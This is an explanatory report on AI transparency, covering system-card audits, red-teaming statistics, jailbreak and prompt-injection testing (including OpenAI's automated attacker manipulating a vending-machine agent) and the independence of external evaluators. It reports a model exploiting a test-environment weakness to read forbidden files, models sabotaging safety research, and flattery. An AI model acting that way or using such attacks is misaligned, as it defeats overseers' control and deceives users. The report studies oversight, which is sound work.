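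| Everything else | 49% | 31% |

A developer could describe everything except its training data, hardware, software and energy use and still score 80% in the Atlas. It would lose at least 29 points in the Index for the same omissions, and another 12 if it also disclosed nothing about use and impact. xAI earned at most three of the Index's 34 points for the resources that go into a model, which include training data and computing.

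The audits also looked at different documents. The Index score is for Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM (2025), which publishes the Index. Stanford HAI reports that xAI shared nothing about that model's risks or what it had done to reduce them. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for a later model, Grok 4.1, and that card concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. They do not specify which xAI models went into the company's score, but xAI may well have become more open about safety in the months between.

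The scoring methods may have widened the gap. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to gather information on six companies and compared its work with their own. For an average of 13 questions per company, the agent found relevant material that they had missed, and for eight it missed material that they had found. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts had to check its findings. An automated system without that check could give credit for disclosures that don't exist. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison between their scores and human scores.

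Each number measures only part of xAI's transparency. The Index is more useful to an author who wants to know whether xAI trained on her books, and the Atlas is more useful to someone worried about weapons.

### Simula's reading of Anthropic's card

Scores of this kind do not measure how a developer presents its results. The Norwegian research laboratory Simula compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and published its main findings in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

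Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal software or private test methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It rated Anthropic higher than either company for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing contamination (test material getting into the training data). However, Anthropic had stopped publishing some of the contamination details it used to give.

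Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. It cites tests in the card by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. Simula also reports weaker handling of self-harm and resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem common to the leading developers.

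The criticism is fair for self-harm, though "quietly" overstates it. Anthropic mentions the decline in the card's executive summary, in a paragraph that first describes performance as similar to that of earlier models. Anthropic then says that a new system prompt largely dealt with the problem, and explains only in the detailed section that the prompt did less to stop the model validating self-harm as a way of coping. On prompt injection, the summary highlights the best result yet on an outside benchmark. This result and Simula's finding can both be true, because the card contains several tests of prompt injection, but someone who read only the summary would get a better impression.

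Simula also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This appears to be the safeguard Anthropic built to stop people using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. Anthropic revised the safeguard and the card on 11 June, two days after publication. The system now passes such requests to an older model, as it does with cybersecurity requests.

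The length of the card makes selective emphasis more effective. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is by someone who routinely reads the system card for each new leading model but admits to skipping parts of this one, which is 319 pages long. A customer choosing between models is unlikely to read more, and will probably rely on the summary.

### Completeness and accuracy

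A complete card can still be wrong, and none of these audits would reveal it. Keyword counts are the crudest measure, since a card with the sentence "we have not tested for bias" could count as covering bias. The Index is stricter because a company must give specific information to earn a point. But its researchers score whether a company has disclosed its energy use, for example, and not whether the figure is correct. Their 89.4% agreement shows that they applied the rules consistently, not that the companies' disclosures were accurate.

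Later corrections show some of what system cards first omitted or got wrong. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card twice in June 2026. The card had described alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, and Anthropic changed the summary to match the body. The card had also described a change to one benchmark's grading that was not in place when Anthropic produced the published scores. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests six days later, adding a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

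These corrections are modest, and the companies deserve credit for publishing them. But a changelog includes only the problems that a developer noticed and chose to fix, so it is a biased sample of errors and weak evidence of how many remain.

A statement can also be an honest judgement that later evidence overturns. That September, in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The June estimate may have been reasonable given what the company knew at the time, but customers who relied on it were relying on an estimate that Anthropic abandoned within three months.

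To measure accuracy, someone would have to rerun a sample of the published tests and compare the results. Anybody can try this with an open-weight model if the developer has released the test materials, but outsiders would often need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model, for the reasons Simula found. Until someone does this on a large scale, nobody will know whether fuller cards are also more accurate.

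### Reasons for withholding information

Developers can defend many omissions on grounds of security or competition. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trade-off between openness, which supports accountability, and secrecy, which keeps information from people who would use it for harm. The defence is strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic published the exact prompts that drew out useful help with a biological weapon, it would give attackers a starting point. Publishing test questions also makes it likely that later models will train on them, which would spoil the test.

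Security is a much weaker reason for withholding environmental information, since it is hard to see how an attacker would use a figure for water consumption. Ten of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, according to Stanford HAI. A competitor might use energy figures to estimate the size of a training run, so companies still have some commercial reason to withhold them.

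IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most and stay in business. It was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the data, and it gives auditors and other external parties access to it. But IBM and the other two top scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may reward openness more than consumers do. A developer competing to have the most capable model has more to lose by describing its methods.

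Copyright is another, less respectable reason for developers not to disclose their training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and a developer that lists its sources may be giving evidence to the next claimant. The company therefore has a good reason to withhold the list, but an author whose work is in the training data has a strong interest in seeing it disclosed.

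A developer with any of these reasons can still say that it has left something out. The Index generally gives credit to a company that explains which contract stops it from disclosing a fact. A reader who knows that Brindle withheld its test prompts for security can ask an independent tester about them. Without any mention of the prompts or the test, the reader can't tell whether Brindle ran it.

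### Proposed reporting standards

Inconsistent formats make omissions harder to spot. Across 100 Hugging Face cards and documentation for five leading models, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. They propose a core of 20 to 30 fields that every high-impact model should report in a form that software can read. A regulator could then, within minutes, list every model without a child-safety test. They recognise that developers might concentrate on the fields that count most towards their documentation score.

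Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for open-weight models. It would record which earlier models influenced the new one, how the developer trained it to behave safely, and how it performed in safety tests. They include the earlier models because developers often train one model on another's output, and downstream users currently have no reliable way to find out which faults or safeguards a model may have inherited.

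Other proposals concern how developers report their tests. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological risks. Under it, developers report what each test measures, how they ran it, and how the result affected their decisions. Proposed Evaluation Cards would apply a similar idea more widely by presenting test results in a common format.

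STREAM comes closer to addressing accuracy than a list of required sections does. Suppose Brindle reports that its model "performed below expert level" on a biology test. That sentence would fill in a field on safety, but an expert reader couldn't evaluate the claim from it. If Brindle also reported the number of questions, how it chose the experts for comparison and how many attempts the model had, the reader could judge whether the test supports the claim. Brindle could still report wrong or invented numbers, and detecting that would require access to the model or the test records.

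## What red-teaming finds and what a clean result means

Red-teamers attack the model itself, so they can find faults that an audit of model cards would miss. Skilled testers nearly always find faults in leading models, and developers usually fix the ones testers report. Red-teaming records are much weaker evidence about the faults that remain than about the faults testers found.

### An exercise from threat model to release

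Brindle would start with its threat model, which centres on a malicious user with somebody else's photograph. The threat model determines what counts as a failure. An office assistant that reads email would need a different one. In an example from CSET, the attacker hides instructions for such an assistant, and the harm is a leak of company data.

Brindle then chooses its testers and decides how much they can see. It could give them only the finished app, or also show them why the picture filter blocked an attempt. OpenAI gave outside testers this kind of information for GPT-5.6, a family of models it released in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations and see immediately how it had classified each attempt. Testers should therefore find faults faster than real attackers, who lack this information.

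The testers log every attempt in full, because Brindle can't easily fix a failure it can't reproduce. Someone must also grade the output. A nude is easy to recognise, but two graders might disagree about a picture that puts the woman in revealing swimwear.

Many teams leave the grading to another AI model. CSET examined 18 tools that can run tests directly on a model, and more than half used an AI grader. None explicitly supported human grading, and CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI graders were.

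After fixing a fault, Brindle should repeat the original attack and try variations on it. It should also send harmless requests, because a model that refused all photo editing would resist every attack. OpenAI reports both kinds of result for biology. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, had a safety score of 94.3% on the most severe requests, and GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, scored 99.8%. But the share of harmless requests that the models did not refuse fell from 98.9% to 97.8%.

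Finally, someone at Brindle decides whether to release the model, restrict it, delay it, or accept the fault.

### Experts, crowds and automated testers

Experts are most useful for finding faults that require specialist knowledge. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team on more than 100 of the company's products. One of its five case studies concerned a video-processing application with an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. A tester who only typed prompts into a chatbot would probably have missed it. The paper gives no overall failure rate and Microsoft's own staff chose the cases, so it is better evidence of the variety of faults than of how common they are.

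Crowds bring a wider range of backgrounds and ideas. In the 2023 exercise at DEF CON, participants held more than 17,000 conversations with the models, working through 21 set challenges in 50-minute sessions. They earned points for making a model fail, so their success rate is a poor estimate of how often the models fail in ordinary use.

The 2024 exercise at DEF CON had a narrower target. The 495 participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and earned cash by showing that the model's documentation needed to change. This tested whether the documentation was accurate, which the audits of model cards did not. But the institute's own representatives judged the participants' reports.

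Automated testers can make far more attempts than people can. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever an attack worked. The defending models earned a reward for resisting the attack and still finishing their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on prompt injection scenarios that GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans succeeded in 13%. These figures don't account for how much effort each attack took. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another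 customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red and earlier versions of it to train its models. One class of attack succeeded at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. These results are good evidence that the training works against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it works against people who try different attacks, because OpenAI had also used GPT-Red to train the model.

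### What 3,000 clean attempts prove

Suppose Brindle's testers make 3,000 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt is independent and has the same probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of *n* clean attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

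*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 clean attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 10,000. To get the upper bound down to ten failures a day, Brindle would need 3 million clean attempts.

A poor grader weakens the result further. If it notices only half of all failures, the upper bound doubles to 0.2%.

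At a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who makes one request will almost certainly see no failure, but someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI reports some results as the chance of at least one successful attack over repeated attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran 1,810 selected prompt injection attacks against GPT-6 Astra and estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%.

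### Why testers' attempts are not a random sample

The 3/*n* calculation applies to ordinary use only if the attempts are a random sample of the conversations that people will have with the model. Red-teamers choose unusual conversations and try much harder than most users to cause a failure, so their success rate will usually be higher than the failure rate in ordinary use. But they can only try attacks they think of, so a clean result may be weak evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who thinks differently.

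The testers' attempts are also related to each other. Suppose Brindle's 3,000 attempts consist of 30 ideas, each reworded 100 times, and rewording never changes whether an idea works. The testers have made only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. This bound applies to the share of similar ideas that would work, and nobody can convert it into failures per day. One working idea may also spread to thousands of people who use the same attack.

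Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a clean result can depend on who does the testing. Four private firms tested its safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company then added defences against them. The results may not conflict, because the firms' jailbreaks counted only if they also preserved the model's ability to do the task. OpenAI's internal testers could also see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Still, a customer who saw only the firms' result would have had too favourable an impression of the safeguards.

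Developers can estimate ordinary failure rates by sampling real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last answer in each with one from the new model, and had software label the results. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy, or 860 a day if the model produced 10 million turns daily. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2.

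Random sampling can easily miss the rare, deliberate misuse that red-teaming looks for. If one conversation in 10 million involves a serious attempt to build a weapon, a random sample of 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one. A developer therefore needs random samples to find common failures and red-teaming to find those that arise from rare, deliberate misuse. OpenAI's sample also excluded conversations that contained images and those from users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models.

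### How long models withstand experts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. The institute had found one in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The time this takes varies greatly, according to the institute's own figures and three other accounts of its testing: a talk by the institute's Xander Davies (*State of Jailbreaks*), an article in The Decoder, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6.

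| Model | Type of request | Expert time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading models | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Model released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| One unnamed model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | *State of Jailbreaks* |
| The same unnamed model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | *State of Jailbreaks* |
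| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours | OpenAI |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is encouraging, but it is based on only two models. The ten-minute attack was already public, so the earlier result mostly shows that the developer had not fixed a known weakness. For the later model, the experts had to invent an attack, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer.

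Defences also vary by subject. If a system card says that a model resisted attempts at biological misuse, a reader might wrongly assume that the model is hard to jailbreak in general. Davies gives this variation as a reason users can post toxic output from a new model soon after its developer has reported strong results.

The times for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 show no clear improvement in cybersecurity. This comparison is rough because the experts had already practised on GPT-5.5 and had extensive access to GPT-5.6's safeguards.

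More capable models were not much harder to attack, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance in data from a public competition. The institute attributes most of the differences to how much effort developers put into building and testing their defences. If that's right, testing and repair make models harder to misuse. But developers who test more may also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of testing.

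### GPT-5.6 before and after a fix

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives results for one attack before and after fixes. The company used over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100s, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks.

With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely impaired the model's skill. With OpenAI's initial safeguards in place, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After further repairs, it succeeded on none.

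Because OpenAI included the model without blocking, the results show that the original safeguards had already stopped most of the tasks and that the repairs stopped the rest. But the 0% applies to one attack, which OpenAI knew about when it made the repairs.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in the same model in every round of testing that OpenAI describes, and some kept working through long tasks. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

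### Findings that changed a release

Developers usually respond to a finding by fixing the fault and launching the product. Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and led to fixes. Outsiders can't always check these fixes. After the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but according to The Decoder, the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

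OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly even though the institute expected to find more jailbreaks. The company argues that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so it aims to make them hard to find and to stop attackers with later safeguards, such as account bans. This strategy is reasonable if those safeguards work, but it means that a serious finding does not necessarily delay a launch.

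Developers more often restrict a release because of what the model can do than because of a particular fault. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview limited to a small group of partners, a restriction it says the US government requested. Anthropic reroutes cybersecurity requests from the public Fable 5 to an older model, so Fable 5 performs about as well on those tasks as the older model does. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. In its tests, the standard version created a working demonstration of an exploit in 2.4% of tasks, compared with 92% for the version available to vetted defenders. These restrictions greatly change what the public receives, and they came from capability tests, which CSET says people often confuse with red-teaming.

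An alleged jailbreak had a more drastic effect on Fable 5, but only after launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model soon after its June 2026 release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and the company had to remove everyone's access to comply. Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, so the public can't tell whether the order was justified.

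Testing can also lead a developer to change how it handles a model internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's cybersecurity tests caused the incident described in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company later added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, and restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra for a period before making it widely available to employees.

Other findings change little. An outside tester saw Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering, even though some of its testers had said the model seemed slightly off.

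None of these records shows how much harm a finding prevented after release. To estimate that, Brindle would need to know how many people would have discovered the retouching trick, how many would have used it, and how many of those would have turned to another tool once Brindle blocked it. The company could count blocked requests, but that wouldn't measure the harm prevented, because a blocked user could make the same picture elsewhere.

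### The "security theater" criticism

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer et al., 2024) compared public accounts of red-teaming exercises with the research literature. The exercises differed in their purpose, what the teams tested, who did the testing and with what resources, and what developers reported or changed afterwards. Feffer and colleagues consider red-teaming valuable, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer.

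Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop on AI testing similarly agreed that the field had no best practices for red-teaming. CSET adds that people often take a promise to red-team a model as an assurance that it will be safe. Red-teaming can't provide that assurance, because it can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none.

Methods can differ even within one company. OpenAI measured its best jailbreak of GPT-5.6 on CyberGym, then two months later used a different benchmark, ExploitBench, to judge jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra. The company had good reason to update its tests as models improved, but readers can't compare the two results to find out how much safer the newer model is.

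An exercise can also be too narrow. CSET notes that most teams test a model in isolation, although many faults arise from its connections to other software. Some developers have begun to test whole products. OpenAI worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in July 2025 to find and fix security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine also involved a complete system.

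Developers asked for simple, comparable failure counts can fairly reply that such counts can mislead. Beaumont reports that one exercise on AI agents found 62,000 vulnerabilities. That would be alarming if testers had made 100,000 attempts, but much less so if they had made 10 million. In OpenAI's tests of resistance to known jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. But OpenAI had built the test from attacks designed to beat earlier models and had switched off the other safeguards that protect users, so the low score does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol gives dangerous answers to 94% of biology questions.

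Ranking developers by raw fault counts could also penalize those who test hardest. If Brindle hired better testers, it would probably find more faults and might look less safe than a competitor that had hired none.

The criticism is therefore right about developers' public claims about red-teaming, but it doesn't show that the exercises are useless. Testers found real faults in the vending machine, Microsoft's video application and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's before-and-after results show that at least one repair worked against the attack it was meant to stop. Common reporting rules would help if they covered the number of attempts, the testers' skill and access, the safeguards in place, and the retest. CSET also suggests testing versions with and without safeguards, as OpenAI did on CyberGym.

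A customer would learn almost nothing from Brindle saying "we extensively red-teamed the model." If the company instead described the retouching trick and the retest, the customer would know what Brindle had fixed, and that the main evidence that the repair worked was one person's two days of retesting.

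## Who does the testing and who can check it

Brindle chose the researcher who tested its repair, decided what she could see and wrote the public account of her work. Real developers have similar control over most tests of their unreleased models, including many they call external. Outside testers now often see much more than ordinary users do, but they work on terms the developer has accepted, and those terms affect what the public learns.

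### How the terms of a test can bias its result

A developer's choice of testers can bias the results even if it doesn't deliberately pick lenient ones. CSET points out that a company's predictions about how its model will affect the world determine who joins the testing team and what they test. A company worried mainly about biological weapons will hire biologists, who may never notice that the model gives dangerous advice to teenagers with eating disorders.

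A paid contractor has a reason to please the developer, who may hire the firm again. Working unpaid removes that incentive but leaves others. METR, a non-profit evaluator, takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and usage credits, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about the pressures it faced. METR needs good relationships with the companies, so it contested relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

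Short tests are more likely to find no problems because testers make fewer attempts, and by the 3/*n* rule a clean result from fewer attempts is also weaker evidence. Limited access also makes clean results more likely, since testers who see only a model's answers may miss signs of deception in its reasoning. Testing an early version can make the released model look safer or less safe than it is, depending on what the developer changes before launch.

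A developer that controls publication can distort the record even if every test is sound. Suppose five teams test Brindle's model and one finds a serious fault. If Brindle blocks that team's report, the public sees only four clean results. METR's pilot had a milder form of this problem, because any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left.

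### Six ways to arrange a test

The table gives the usual terms, though individual contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the testers | Who pays | What testers can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Developer | Developer | Potentially everything | Developer |
| Paid contractor | Developer | Developer | What the contract allows | Usually the developer |
| Non-profit evaluator | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Donors or the developer | What the two sides negotiate | Evaluator, often subject to review or redaction |
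| Government institute | Institute, with the developer's cooperation | Taxpayers | What the two sides negotiate | Institute, subject to any agreement |
| Public bounty | Developer sets the entry rules | Developer, for successful attacks | Usually the finished product | Depends on the bounty's rules |
| No agreement | Researchers themselves | Researchers or their funders | Public products and open-weight models | Researchers, within the law |

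In-house testers have the best access to a model but the least independence, and the reverse is true of researchers who have no agreement with the developer. METR, an outside evaluator, has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with the companies, and several DeepSeek and Qwen models without any company involvement. Open weights make testing without the developer's involvement much easier, because the developer can't withdraw access once people have downloaded the model.

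Public bounties can still restrict who takes part and what participants may disclose. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT Agent's biology safeguards, but it vetted applicants and required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Bounties also reward successful attacks, so they provide little evidence of how hard unsuccessful participants tried.

### The terms of recent external tests

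METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering. METR does not say how many days it had. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. The two organisations informally understood that this review would cover only confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust oversight.

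For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, METR had ten business days of access through the API. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR had the same amount of time with Claude Mythos 5.1 and could see the model's reasoning, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Its own tests only supplemented this information. An evaluation by an independent organisation can therefore depend heavily on the developer's own data.

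The version tested can matter as much as the time. On 9 November, METR published a summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 that contained METR's observations from 23 September about an early snapshot. By the time it published the summary, METR had completed a broader assessment with much more internal information, and it referred readers to that instead.

Government testers also depend on what companies will share. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), working with the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. They had the full chain of thought for the three Anthropic models but not for GPT-5, so they had less evidence to explain GPT-5's behaviour.

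*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of access periods disclosed by companies and testers, reports that the institute had eight days with Opus 4.5 before its release and three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. These figures can't establish an industry average, because miclchen used an AI model and only spot-checked its work, and many tests have no published duration.

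### What developers say about the tests

In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that the model is far from replacing its researchers and that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". But METR had specified that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, because a finding can be consistent with a conclusion without strongly testing it.

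Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), states that external evaluators including METR and Frontier Design tested the model. That sentence does not mention that METR had ten business days or that it had not assessed the model's alignment.

Developers' claims about their own tests deserve the same questions. The system card also reports that Anthropic, which ran the search itself, found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. This may well be right, since Anthropic's staff know the system better than outsiders do, but a reader needs to know how "critical" differs from "serious" and how long the search lasted.

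Some outside reviewers have publicly disagreed with a developer that gave them access. In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the company's models was low in July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These disagreements are good evidence that Anthropic's involvement did not make METR simply repeat the company's views, but weaker evidence about any criticisms that went unpublished.

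### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Under the terms described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories, and it decides which material falls into them.

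In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and describe the redactions that mattered. Readers know that important evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether it supports METR's conclusions.

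Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

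Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority. A bank can't dismiss its government examiner for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, whereas METR needs Anthropic's continued consent. But well-informed reviewers like METR can still find weaknesses that a company has missed, even without legal power. According to METR's *Updates*, an October 2026 review by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

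Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a government guaranteed their access, evaluators would have less reason to protect their relationship with the company they evaluate.

### What the EU's 2025 Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has stronger rules on outside testing than the American state laws. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests.

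The Code allows two exceptions to outside testing. A developer can skip the test for a particular risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. It can also go ahead without the test if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

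Both exceptions have sensible purposes. Without the first, a developer might have to repeat a full external test for a trivial update, and without the second, a shortage of experts could block a release. But the first relies heavily on the developer's own judgement that two models are similar. The second could reward developers for offering testers poor terms, since a developer that gives little access or insists on secrecy may struggle to find anyone willing to do the work.

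The Code also describes at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR had half that time with Opus 5.5, and the UK institute had less than a sixth with Opus 4.6. These cases suggest that outside testers often get less time than European regulators and the signatories consider normal. They do not prove a breach, because the Code allows exceptions and other testers may have had longer.

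### Protecting uninvited researchers and disclosing terms

Suppose an outside researcher in Lisbon suspects that the retouching trick still works in Portuguese. To find out, she would have to ask the model to undress the woman in a photograph. Even if she used a picture of herself, the request would break Brindle's terms of use. Brindle could close her account or threaten to sue, so she may decide not to try.

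Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor for such researchers in 2024. Companies would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that follows set rules. The EU Code contains a version of this promise for independent evaluators who test a model after its release. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

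The main objection to protecting researchers is that an attacker caught misusing a model could claim to be one. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore supports protecting only researchers who follow established good practice, without leaving a gap in liability. That could exclude amateurs who find real faults but don't know the rules, so the rules need to be short and public.

The Lisbon researcher also needs somewhere to send her finding. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports, wider disclosure programmes at AI companies, and a central body to pass reports to every developer affected. Software security has long had similar arrangements. A shared channel would be especially useful for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on Brindle's model may also work on a competitor's.

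For tests that companies do arrange, Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards" in 2025. They said every evaluation report should identify the testers and disclose the test's scope, methods, access, safeguards for integrity and review process. Brindle's card would show that the company chose the researcher and wrote the account, and that she spent two days retesting the repair in English. An audit card can't remove a conflict of interest, but it lets readers consider the conflict when they judge the results.

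*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further with four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

- Level 1 was the peak of existing practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
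- Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out deception by the company on anything important.

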